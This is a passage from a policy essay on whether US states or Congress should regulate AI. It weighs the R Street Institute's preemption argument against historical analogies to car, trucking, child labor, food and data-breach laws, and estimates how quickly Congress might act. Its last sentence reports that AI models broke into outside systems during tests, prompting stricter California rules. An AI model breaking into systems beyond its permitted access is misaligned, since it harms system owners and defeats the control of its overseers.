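In an article for the R Street Institute, Frazier and Thierer argue that it is a mistake to treat AI like "pencils and pork bellies". A state can regulate a crop without changing how it grows in other states, they say, but a small change in how a company trains a model can change the model's answers for everyone. They conclude that a state rule on AI can easily become a rule for the whole country, especially because no company can afford to train a model to two standards.

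But Congress heard much the same argument about cars. In 1967 a House committee said that carmakers had to make design decisions far in advance and needed consistent rules to produce cars cheaply. The industry still built cars to two standards for decades. Meeting two standards costs more for AI, where training is the main expense, but earlier industries also made products that were costly to vary from state to state.

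This objection mostly doesn't apply to disclosure laws, because they don't require changes to the model. The R Street article concedes that some AI rules may leave the product sold elsewhere unchanged, though it says these are hard to distinguish from rules that do change it. It also calls the California and New York acts more moderate than earlier versions, and suggests that Congress could set similar standards nationally.

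Frazier and Thierer also rely on industrial analogies. They cite the states' conflicting rules on ships and ports in the 1780s, and a 1981 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks. They disagree with defenders of state law about which analogy fits. The truck case is a poor comparison for a duty to file a report, but a good one for a state rule on how developers train models, because a trucking company could not change its trucks at the Iowa border and a developer cannot retrain a model for one state's users.

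Child labor law is a poor guide by the same standard. North Carolina's age limit never changed the cloth that a South Carolina mill could make, so the history of child labor law offers no evidence about state laws that change a product everywhere.

### Whether AI will follow a slower timetable

Child labor reformers could reuse an old draft, because a minimum age of fourteen meant the same thing in 1938 as in 1916. AI laws go out of date much faster. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, used about 3 percent of the computing operations that would have brought it under California's vetoed bill, yet it beat leading models from a few months earlier on a test of general reasoning. The three state acts passed since then use the same threshold.

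Britain's red flag law had a similar defect. Parliament wrote it for steam engines that weighed up to fourteen tons, but it still applied to one-ton cars in 1896, when Parliament dropped the flag requirement.

Requiring federal permission would add to the problem. The National Research Council found that California asked for a waiver for its rules on cars' diagnostic systems in August 1990 and got it in October 1996. In 1999 federal officials ruled on standards for the 1996 to 1998 model years, which were already over. If states needed a waiver for each new AI rule and officials took as long, developers would replace the models it covered many times before it took effect.

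The other histories suggest that Congress can move much faster than it did on child labor. Congress took 32 years to get from Senator Beveridge's 1906 bill to the 1938 act, and 27 years to get from the first broad food bill to the 1906 act. But it overrode state car standards six years after California's first requirement, state email laws six years after Nevada passed the first one, and Vermont's food labeling law two years after the state enacted it. A federal override six years after California's SB 53 would come in 2031. If the ideas in the 2026 federal AI bills took as long as Beveridge's to become lasting law, that would happen in 2058.

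Congress moved quickly when the affected industry as a whole wanted a federal law more than it feared one. It moved slowly when businesses fought the law, as the cotton mills did, or wanted different things, as food companies did. The child labor and food bills also faced constitutional objections that have mostly disappeared since *United States v. Darby*. The speed of the technology does not explain the difference, since computing changed quickly after 2002 and Congress still passed no general breach law.

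AI developers want relief from state laws, but they disagree about what to accept in return, and the two parties in Congress disagree about whether states should be free to go further. These disagreements are reasons to expect Congress to act more slowly than it did on the email law.

A disaster or scandal could bring a federal AI law forward by years, so the average of past intervals is a poor guide to when Congress will act. Congress passed the food and meat laws within months of *The Jungle*, and nearly half the states passed breach laws in the year of the ChoicePoint breach. California ordered stricter AI rules in September 2026 after models broke into outside systems during tests.
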